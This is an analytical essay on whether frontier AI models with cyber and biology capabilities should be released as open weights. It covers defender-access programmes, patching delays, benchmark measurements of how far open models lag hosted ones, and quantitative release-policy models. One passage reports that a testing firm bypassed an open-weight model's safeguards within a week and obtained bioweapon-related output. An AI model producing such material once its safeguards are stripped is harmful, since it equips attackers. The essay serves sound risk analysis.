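In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services. It chose partners whose compromise could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The programme then had about 200 members, but Anthropic wrote in the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

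OpenAI reaches smaller organisations mainly through security companies, which use its models on their customers' behalf, so the customers do not get the models themselves. According to the commentator jakubfras in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, individuals can apply directly, but proving their identity does not guarantee access to the specialist model. In August 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* that "too many defenders still lack access". Hugging Face, which handles a large part of the world's open models, had been one of them and got the access it needed only after the attack.

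Both companies have since opened their programmes further. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through its code-scanning product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, 2026, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. The money goes first to defenders with few resources (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). In October, Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three levels of access for which security teams can apply.

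Open weights would reach people these programmes miss, such as a lone maintainer in a country neither company serves, or a firm whose contracts forbid sending data outside the firm. They would not reach everyone, since a small organisation may lack the hardware to run a large model or the staff to act on what it finds.

### From a finding to a patched machine

A vulnerability report protects nobody until someone has verified the flaw, written a patch and installed it. The first two steps can be quick. On 17 November 2026, the researchers who had found a serious flaw in Java, which many business systems run on, published it early because it had leaked. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers issued fixes that same afternoon. But each organisation then had to replace Java everywhere it was installed, including inside other packaged programs, and the usual scanning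 tools would not find those copies.

Most flaws take longer to patch. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If that average covers only patched flaws, it understates the delay, because 455 of the 530 flaws were still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports. A software maker also cannot start work on a patch until it knows about the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix appeared.

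A patch can put slow users at greater risk, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Google found at least one operation in which AI agents turn newly released patches into working attacks without human help. In November the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. Other users take years to update. Criminals who planted malicious code on 178 organisations' websites that month included tools for attacking iPhone software from 2018 to 2023, presumably because they expected to find some still in use. Some equipment never gets a patch, and the manufacturer SonicWall was telling customers to replace an old generation of its firewalls.

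Patching has increased sharply. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, and Hackaday attributes much of the increase to AI tools. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws publicly catalogued in 2026, CISA had listed only about 200 as known to have been exploited. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. The typical fix therefore gains defenders little, though some of these flaws may have gone unexploited partly because they were patched in time.

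The OpenSSH developers have seen several bugs that AI tools identified and that a different researcher then found independently, which helps the critics' case. While a developer withholds a model for testing, someone else, possibly an attacker, may find a flaw that the model could have found already.

Even so, as both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge, too few people in 2026 can check reports, fix flaws and install patches. Giving a stronger model to many more defenders would increase the number of reports faster than the number of patches. Models can write patches too, but someone still has to check that the patches do not break anything. Canonical, which produces the Ubuntu operating system, has begun offering AI-written patches to customers willing to test them before its own engineers finish reviewing them. If this works, widely available models could speed up repair as well as discovery,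 which would strengthen the critics' argument.

### Why pathogens are different

A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, but defending against a new pathogen requires people to notice an outbreak, identify the cause, develop a vaccine or drug, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and give it to one person at a time. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and in December regulators authorised the first vaccines that had passed large trials. This was exceptionally fast, but billions of people still waited until 2021 or later for a dose. Designing the vaccines took a small part of that time, so AI that sped up design would leave most of the delay in place unless it also sped up trials and manufacturing.

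Defenders in biology also have few weaknesses they can find and fix in advance. A programmer who learns of a software flaw can fix it before anyone attacks, but someone who learns from a model that a certain change would make a virus more dangerous cannot remove the human body's vulnerability to it. That knowledge stays hazardous until there is a vaccine. The custom of publishing software flaws after 90 days makes sense only because that is usually enough time for a patch. Even if there is a good vaccine against one pathogen, an attacker can choose another.

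Better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and routine testing of sewage for signs of an outbreak all work against many pathogens, and governments can put them in place before any attack. But they depend mostly on money and construction, so giving more people a stronger language model would do little to speed them up.

Attackers face fewer of these delays once they have a pathogen, although making one is hard and a language model's help is only part of what they need. CBS News reported that Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, took a week to bypass the safeguards of the open-weight model Kimi 2.6, which then produced dangerous material, including on bioweapons. This shows that the model would answer, but not that a reader could carry out what it described. In biology, if releasing a model turns out to be a mistake, attackers can use it at once, while the benefits of defenders'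 work with it may take years to reach the public.

Critics can fairly reply that hosted safeguards also obstruct legitimate biologists. A vaccine team refused help during an epidemic would be in Hugging Face's position, with more at stake. That risk is a good reason for providers to arrange access for such teams beforehand, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

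### How far the objection moves the numbers

In the invented example, a missed capability in open weights does 10 units of harm a month, or 600 in all. Suppose the capability is finding software flaws. Defenders who download the same weights can find the same flaws, even though the testers missed the capability. If defenders need six months to patch the most important systems, a tenth of the harm might then continue on machines that nobody updates. The total harm would be 60 units in the first six months and 54 over the remaining 54 months, or 114. The tolerated probability would rise from 1% to about 5%.

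Patching on the scale seen so far would reduce the harm less. If half the harm continues after the six months, the loss is 330 and the tolerated probability is 1.8%. For a biological capability, suppose it takes three years to develop and distribute adequate defences, after which a tenth of the harm continues.

| | Loss if the capability is there, L | Tolerated probability, B/L |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 20 | 30% |
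| Open weights, cyber: defences in 6 months, a tenth of the harm remains | 114 | 5.3% |
| Open weights, cyber: defences in 6 months, half of the harm remains | 330 | 1.8% |
| Open weights, biology: defences in 36 months, a tenth of the harm remains | 384 | 1.6% |
| Open weights, no defence | 600 | 1% |

The objection can therefore justify a standard for cyber capabilities up to about five times looser than the original, provided defenders use their access quickly. It barely changes the standard for biology. Even the loosest cyber standard is much stricter than the 30% figure for hosting.

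Early access can loosen the cyber standard further. If selected defenders complete the same patching during six months of hosted access, and the developer then publishes, the harm starts at 1 unit a month and totals 54 over the remaining 54 months. The remaining benefit is 5.4 units, so the tolerated probability is 10%. If their patches only halve the harm, it is 2%, barely higher than if the developer published at once. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), early access gives defenders a head start only if they put their protection in place before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release.

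A developer cannot release a model's software skills while withholding its knowledge of biology, because the same weights hold both. The 6 units of benefit must therefore outweigh the expected losses from both risks combined. If the developer thinks there is a 3% chance of a missed cyber capability with a loss of 114, the expected loss is 3.4 units. That leaves 2.6 units for biology, so the developer can tolerate about a 0.7% chance of a missed biology capability. Developers can try to separate the two by removing hazardous biology from the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but they then need evidence that the removal worked and that an attacker cannot restore the knowledge.

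## How soon rivals replicate a withheld capability

In the invented example, publishing a model with a missed capability causes 600 units of harm because nobody else offers that capability for five years. Critics of premise 4 find the five-year gap unrealistic. If another company publishes a comparable model six months later, people who want to misuse one can download that instead, so a developer that held back its own model has prevented only six months of harm.

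The critics rely on the idea of marginal risk, which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied to open models in 2024. As Commey summarises their argument, assessors must compare an open model's risk with that of its substitutes. A model that explains how to make a poison adds almost no risk if a library book explains it just as well.

Whether one model can substitute for another depends on the task. Commey points out that one model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion, reconstructing an attack or installing patches. A critic therefore has to say which capability a rival will replicate as well as when, and most of the public evidence is about timing.

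### How many months open models trail hosted ones

Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding an older hosted model that scores about the same as the best open one and counting the months between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

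The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers re-estimated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as level with an older one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the re-estimates, a lenient test. If the open model's main score must be higher, the average lag grows to six months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a hosted model only 3.4 months older.

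These figures probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It added that outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which may exaggerate the gap on private tests. Epoch's index also omits models with too few public scores, and companies do not always release their best models.

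Measures of cyber skill are more directly relevant to the danger in question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the cyber gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with some technical background to problems that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in tests on open models released between January and September 2025.

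AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 sequential steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks, and a model may stall for lack of persistence rather than lack of cyber skill. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

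Newer results show a longer lag in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI has a separate cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model can construct exploits (*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on this index, matched the level hosted models had reached six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models*). In September, it had found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

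| Who measured, and what | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | the best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, general index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
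| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A developer deciding whether to publish a frontier model could reasonably expect an open rival within four to seven months, so the example's assumption of a rival at month 6 is fair. A developer whose model leads only among open models may have less time. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to Forkast, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

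The averages are less useful after a sudden advance. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. AISI warned that its four-month figure, which is based on models released up to February 2026, does not predict whether open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI also cautioned against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so those results are little help in estimating how soon a rival would replicate a missed capability in biology.

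### Why a similar score may hide a different capability

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks, but its cyber skills were much weaker than those of the leading American models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it just before Moonshot published the weights and describe the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and records how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack.

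| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The second row is probably the most relevant to a missed capability. An attacker who gets partway through an exploit may only have crashed a program, so a model that scores 32% may pose much less than 32% of the danger of one with full marks. On the simulated network, the average can instead understate the danger. Kimi K3 typically stopped around the middle, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to succeed. Both institutes call the assessment preliminary, and the network has no defenders trying to stop the intruder.

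According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, one possible explanation for the gap is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, which contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for it. If so, a hosted model's safeguards can slow competitors in replicating its dangerous skills, even when they copy its other skills.

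GLM-5.2 showed the reverse pattern a month earlier. CAISI found that its general ability was about level with GPT-5.2, released six months before, while its cyber ability was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before. CAISI still judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. A developer who looked only at general benchmarks would have expected this level of cyber ability two months later than it arrived.

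GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

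The comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview rests on small numbers. In Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six could easily be chance. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on all of them (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Four successes against six are too few to show which model is better, or that they are equally good.

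Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly that open weights are riskier, so its findings need independent support. CAISI had ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber skills twelve days earlier. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. Both results confirm that the model is dangerous when skilled people use it. Neither establishes whether it matches Mythos Preview, and Epoch's cyber index suggests that it falls slightly short. Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview in January or February, six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release in August.

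Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3*, a post on the company blog noze, notes that some of the rival scores in one of Z.ai's comparisons did not come from Z.ai's own tests. Depending on the benchmark, GLM-5.3 was ahead of the best hosted models, level with a model from April, or half a year behind.

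All of these tests concern skills that researchers knew to look for. A developer cannot check whether a rival has replicated a capability that the developer has not discovered in its own model. At best, it can treat rivals' lag on known skills as a rough guide and allow for the possibility that a rival's model lacks the undiscovered capability.

### What it takes to run a large open model

A published model is an adequate substitute only for people who can run it. GLM-5.3 uses a base model with 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a quarter of the usual size, the weights take up 350 gigabytes, while the best consumer graphics cards hold about 32. The newsletter *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a smaller figure for the published weights, 320 billion parameters,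 which would still need about 160 gigabytes at the same compression. Running the model at a useful speed requires a server with several specialised chips.

Volunteers reduce this obstacle quickly. According to noze, they had published several compressed versions within three days of the release, and people had downloaded one set more than 74,000 times by 2 September. Z.ai also documented how to run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, so users do not depend on Nvidia's. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

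People without a server can rent one or pay a company to run an open model for them. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their makers' advertised prices, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6. A company that runs an open model for others can watch for misuse, as Anthropic does with Claude, but a customer it bans can switch to another company or install the model on a rented server.

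The hardware therefore does little to delay a criminal group with a few thousand dollars. It matters more for individuals who want to work unobserved at home, and they may have to wait for a smaller model of equal ability.

### A rival's release at month 6

In the example, suppose a rival publishes an equally dangerous model six months after the developer would have published its own. The harm attributable to the developer falls from 600 units to 60, because people could do the remaining 540 units of harm with the rival's model. If the developer's model still brings its full 6 units of benefit, the tolerated probability rises from 1% to 10%.

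But the rival's model may also replace the benefits, since a programmer or laboratory that would have used the first model can use the second from month 6. The developer's release then adds only six months of benefits, or 0.6 units, and 0.6/60 is 1%, the original figure.

In general, let g be the share of the later benefits that the rival's model replaces and h the share of the later harm. The developer's benefit is 6 − 5.4g and its loss is 600 − 540h, so the tolerated probability is 1% × (1 − 0.9g)/(1 − 0.9h). This is above 1% only if h is larger than g, so the critics' objection holds only if the rival's model replaces a larger share of the harm than of the benefits. If it replaces a smaller share of the harm, the rival's release is a reason for a stricter standard.

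| What the rival's model replaces from month 6 | Benefit, B | Loss under open release, L | Tolerated probability, hosted | Tolerated probability, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 600 | 30% | 1% |
| The harm | 6 | 60 | 30% | 10% |
| The harm and the benefits | 0.6 | 60 | 3% | 1% |
| The benefits | 0.6 | 600 | 3% | 0.1% |
| The harm, with a 50% chance | 6 | 330 | 30% | 1.8% |

Given the hosted column, defenders of the irreversibility argument should concede that when the rival replaces the harm, the standard for open weights is only three times stricter than the one for hosting, down from thirty. This holds whatever happens to the benefits, because the hosted model causes harm for 2 months and the published one adds harm for 6. If the rival replaces the benefits too, the gap narrows because the standard for hosting becomes stricter, which the critics probably did not intend.

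There is a good case that a rival's model can replace a withheld model more easily for harmful uses than for beneficial ones. An attacker needs one model that works and has no reason to care who made it. A hospital may need a model that its regulator accepts, that handles its patients' language and that comes from a country its lawyers trust. So American companies might not accept a Chinese model as a substitute for an American one, although criminals would. Having several open models may also be worth more than having one, because researchers can check whether a finding holds across them.

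In the opposite case, most benefits come from ordinary skills such as coding and summarising, which every leading model has, while a capability that testers missed may come from something peculiar to one company's training. In the last row of the table, there is only an even chance that the rival's model has the same missed capability, and the tolerated probability is 1.8%, not 10%, even if all the benefits remain.

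Rivals may replicate a model's dangerous skills before or after its general usefulness, and recent open models give examples of both. If rivals matched the dangerous skills after four months and the usefulness after six, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest, release would add 0.6 units of benefit and, if the developer had missed a dangerous capability, 40 of harm. The developer could then tolerate a 1.5% chance of having missed one. If rivals matched the usefulness after six months but the dangerous skills only after twelve, which is closer to the case of Kimi K3, the developer could tolerate only a 0.5% chance. The critics' case is strongest when an equally capable open model already exists, because release then adds almost no harm. The decision then depends on how sure the developer can be that the two models are equal.

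### When every developer can cite the next one

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one developer that cannot influence the others, but it can mislead if every developer uses it. Suppose two companies have models with the same missed capability, and one will publish now and the other in six months. Publication now by either company causes 600 units of harm that would not occur if both held back. The first company counts only 60 of those units, because the second would have released the capability anyway. The second counts none, because the capability is already public. Neither company's calculation includes the other 540 units.

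When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, they warned that each open release can raise the baseline for judging how much risk the next one adds. GLM-5.3 has since raised that baseline for hacking. A company that releases a model with similar hacking skills can now fairly claim that it adds little risk, and so can the company after it.

Even the framework that Z.ai helped to write has this weakness. Its full standard applies only to models more capable than the best hosted ones, so each advance in hosted models raises the level that open developers can reach without fully meeting the standard. But for an attacker, a hosted model with strong safeguards is a poor substitute for an open one, and a withheld model is no substitute. Mythos Preview was of no use to criminals before GLM-5.3 appeared, unless one of them had stolen it.

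A developer's restraint may also influence its rivals, which would raise the harm attributable to publishing above 60 units. If withholding the model has a 20% chance of persuading the only rival to withhold too, the attributable harm is 60 + 0.2 × 540 = 168, and the tolerated probability falls from 10% to 3.6%. With three rivals who each independently have a 20% chance of withholding in response, the chance that all of them do is below 1%, and the tolerated probability rises back above 9%. Voluntary restraint therefore achieves most when very few companies can publish a comparable model.

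Axios reported in August that Chinese developers were pressing ahead with cyber skills in open models while some American companies slowed their releases over security risks. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks. That delay is short compared with the months-long gap between open and hosted models, but it shows that the company accepted some obligation to wait. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the GLM-5.3 announcement by publicly warning about open models whose cyber skills approach the best available.

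A rule could stop developers from justifying their own releases by pointing to the next developer's, but only if it covers enough of them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that both companies' models have the missed capability. A rule that stops only the first company from publishing prevents 5% of 60, or 3 units of expected harm, but gives up as much as 6 units of benefit. A rule that stops both prevents 30 units of expected harm and gives up at most 12 units of benefit. The restriction is therefore a mistake if it covers only the first company, but clearly worthwhile if it covers both.

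The American government's approach in 2026 appears to leave out open models, for which the irreversibility argument supports the strictest evidence requirements. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The framework "reportedly" does not cover open-source models so far. The article doesn't single out Chinese models, as some accounts do, and an exemption for open models would apply equally to American ones such as gpt-oss.

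If the report is right, the government reviews models that their makers can withdraw but not those that nobody can recall. Officials may have practical reasons. Z.ai and Moonshot have little incentive to submit models under a voluntary American framework, and reviewing only American open models would produce the one-sided rule in the calculation above. But the government could test foreign open models without their makers' cooperation, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Such tests come too late to prevent a release, but other developers can use them to judge what their own models would add to what is already public.

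## Whom withholding delays and what the time is used for

A developer that withholds its weights delays only the people who cannot get the same capability some other way. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined who those people are when AI researchers are deciding whether to publish work that others could misuse. In 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile.

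According to Shevlane and Dafoe, whether publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to produce it. For published weights this group is large, because people who download a model don't have to pay to train one. The same two conditions apply to defenders, who also need a fix that works and an easy way to distribute it. Software makers can usually supply both. But when criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, there was no patch to install, because people will go on recognising each other by voice.

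Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does. They left out benefits unrelated to security. They also wrote before models could find software flaws in large numbers, so their more favourable view of disclosing such flaws may now apply to part of AI research.

Under one proposal, researchers could not justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They would instead choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This avoids a situation in which two companies each cite the other's release to justify their own, but it is of little help to a developer whose rivals will publish regardless of what it does.

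### How fast each group finds a substitute

Commey puts these considerations into a mathematical framework. A laboratory has a model that people can use for attack or defence, and Commey ranks four policies by their value to society:

- controlled access, through hosting or vetting;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before its public release;
- immediate open weights with default safeguards;
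- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

While a laboratory withholds its model, both defenders and sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for substitutes. In Commey's model, each group finds one at a constant average rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The rates for separate routes, including theft, distillation and a competitor's release, add up. In the baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and defenders a rate of 0.70, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. A third group, opportunistic attackers, has little access to substitutes and grows when a model is free to download.

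A group that finds a substitute at rate λ has the capability after t years of withholding with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Release raises that probability to 1, so if the capability is worth q to the group, release at that date adds an expected q·e^(−λt). The table gives these amounts after one year.

| | Adversaries' rate and q | Defenders' rate and q | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
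| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2; 1 | 1.5; 1 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| Baseline | 0.95; 1.10 | 0.70; 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Adversaries find substitutes faster, but the capability is much more useful to them | 2; 5 | 0.5; 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The critics' claim that withholding mainly hurts defenders is true only under some conditions. In the first row, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders, because most defenders would have had a substitute within the year. Even in the baseline, where defenders gain slightly more than sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers gain almost the full value of the capability.

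Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, but an open model from a rival reaches all of them on the same day. Researchers have measured lags of four to seven months, which is in line with two such releases a year. If releases arrive at that rate and each group keeps its other routes to substitutes, the gains in the first row shrink to 0.111 for adversaries and 0.030 for defenders. Both gain much less from the release, but adversaries still gain 3.7 times as much as defenders.

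### When open release beats control

Controlled access achieves less the faster adversaries find substitutes. In a simple version of the framework, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey derives the rate of substitution above which open release becomes the better policy.

Let H be the total harm sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start and would never have got it otherwise. Let N be the net value of everything else that release changes, including the gains to defenders and ordinary users, opportunistic misuse, and the lasting loss from weights nobody can recall. If adversaries would never find a substitute, release is worth N − H. If they already have one, it is worth N. Between these extremes, release wins when the adversaries' rate is above

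λ* = ρ(H − N)/N,

where ρ is the discount rate, which gives later effects less weight. Commey sets it at 0.35. If N is half of H, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better when adversaries would need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If N is a tenth of H, they would have to need less than four months.

No threshold exists if N is zero or negative. Release then does more harm than good even if every sophisticated adversary already has the capability, because it equips opportunistic attackers or causes too large a lasting loss. A critic who shows that China or Russia would get the capability anyway removes H from the comparison but must still show that N is positive. If N is larger than H, release is better no matter how slowly adversaries find substitutes.

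The irreversibility argument affects this calculation through N, the lasting loss. Commey treats N as an input and, in the baseline, sets it at 0.38 units for open weights with safeguards and 0.52 for open weights with minimal restrictions. The framework can show how much the results depend on N, but not how large N is.

### What the simulations show

In the full comparison, Commey counted how often each policy came out best across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, assuming that a large gap between adversaries' and defenders' capabilities does disproportionate damage.

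| Policy | Welfare with the baseline inputs | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs and are not probabilities. With narrower ranges, controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges, it is best in 32.3%, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights, while the share for minimal restrictions rises from 0.5% to 10.6%.

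How quickly adversaries find substitutes matters less than how much opportunistic misuse there is. Controlled access is best in 25.3% of combinations of assumptions when adversaries are slowest relative to defenders and in 12.9% when they are fastest. It is best in 2.5% when opportunistic misuse is lowest and in 38.2% when it is highest. Assumptions about benefits also have a large effect, and the main set includes only combinations in which wider release brings larger benefits.

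The strong result for safeguarded open weights also depends on an optimistic assumption about how much misuse the safeguards deter. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse even though anyone can remove them, and the figure is at least 30% throughout the main set of combinations. These figures may be too high, since people can download copies with the safeguards already removed. Lower figures would favour controlled access or a defender-first window.

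Commey describes the inputs as illustrative and lists six quantities that remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different defenders need to get one they can legally use, and at what cost;
- how long it takes to turn access into tested protection that is in use;
- how many attackers only a free public release would equip, and how much harm they would do;
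- how much protection wider participation adds, and how its cost compares with the cost of attack;
- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defenders, and how long an exception takes.

The measured lags between open and hosted models are weak evidence of when a particular criminal group or hospital has a working tool, because they measure only the months between two releases.

In the invented example, the tolerated probability depends on how the harm is split between attackers. Suppose sophisticated adversaries would privately obtain a substitute after six months, while other attackers would depend on the published weights for all 60. If each group does half of the harm, the loss attributable to release is 330 units, 30 from the sophisticated adversaries and 300 from the others, and the tolerated probability rises from 1% to 1.8%. If sophisticated adversaries do nine-tenths of the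 harm, it rises to 5.3%. The other attackers then still cause more than half of the attributable loss, because they have no other source.

### When a defender-first window works

Commey gives the probability that the selected defenders deploy their protection in time, ahead of both the adversaries' substitute and the public release, as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts a year. The chance of success is about 11%. Making the window endless would raise it only to one in nine, because adversaries usually finish first.

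The table applies the formula to other speeds.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | 3-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 11% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 32% | 49% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's baseline) | 12.6 months (Commey's baseline) | 42% | 70% |
| 6 weeks | 6 months | 73% | 80% |

If adversaries need six months, cutting the defenders' time from six months to six weeks helps more than extending the window from three months to a year. Funding the testing and installation of patches may therefore help more than a longer embargo. Even with the fast defenders in the last row, a two-week window like Z.AI's for GLM-5.3 would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

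The formula describes one typical deployment. It leaves out patches that don't work and the chance that a selected defender leaks the model. It also assumes that the chance of substitution stays constant, but a developer that knows a rival will publish in March can plan around that date.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about defender-first access. In their game, a laboratory chooses when to release a model, and then an attacker and a defender race to exploit or patch the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides the same stronger model does not help the defender and can leave it worse off, because it still has more steps to complete. Giving the model to the defender first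 was the laboratory's best choice across the range of inputs tested.

The two analyses differ mainly in what they assume an attacker can do while a model is withheld. Landolt and colleagues assume the attacker stays one model generation behind until public release, while Commey assumes it can find a substitute at any time. Events in 2026 favour Commey's assumption for cyber capabilities, since GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement. Landolt and colleagues also took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models, so their result needs support from actual patching records.

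Both analyses begin with a capability that the laboratory knows about, which limits how far they apply to one it has missed. Defenders can't prepare for a danger nobody has recognised, so the window becomes useful only once someone discovers the missed capability.

### Time to adapt

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, observed that limiting the spread of AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that it hinders beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. They urged governments and others to reduce the damage a given capability can do once it has spread.

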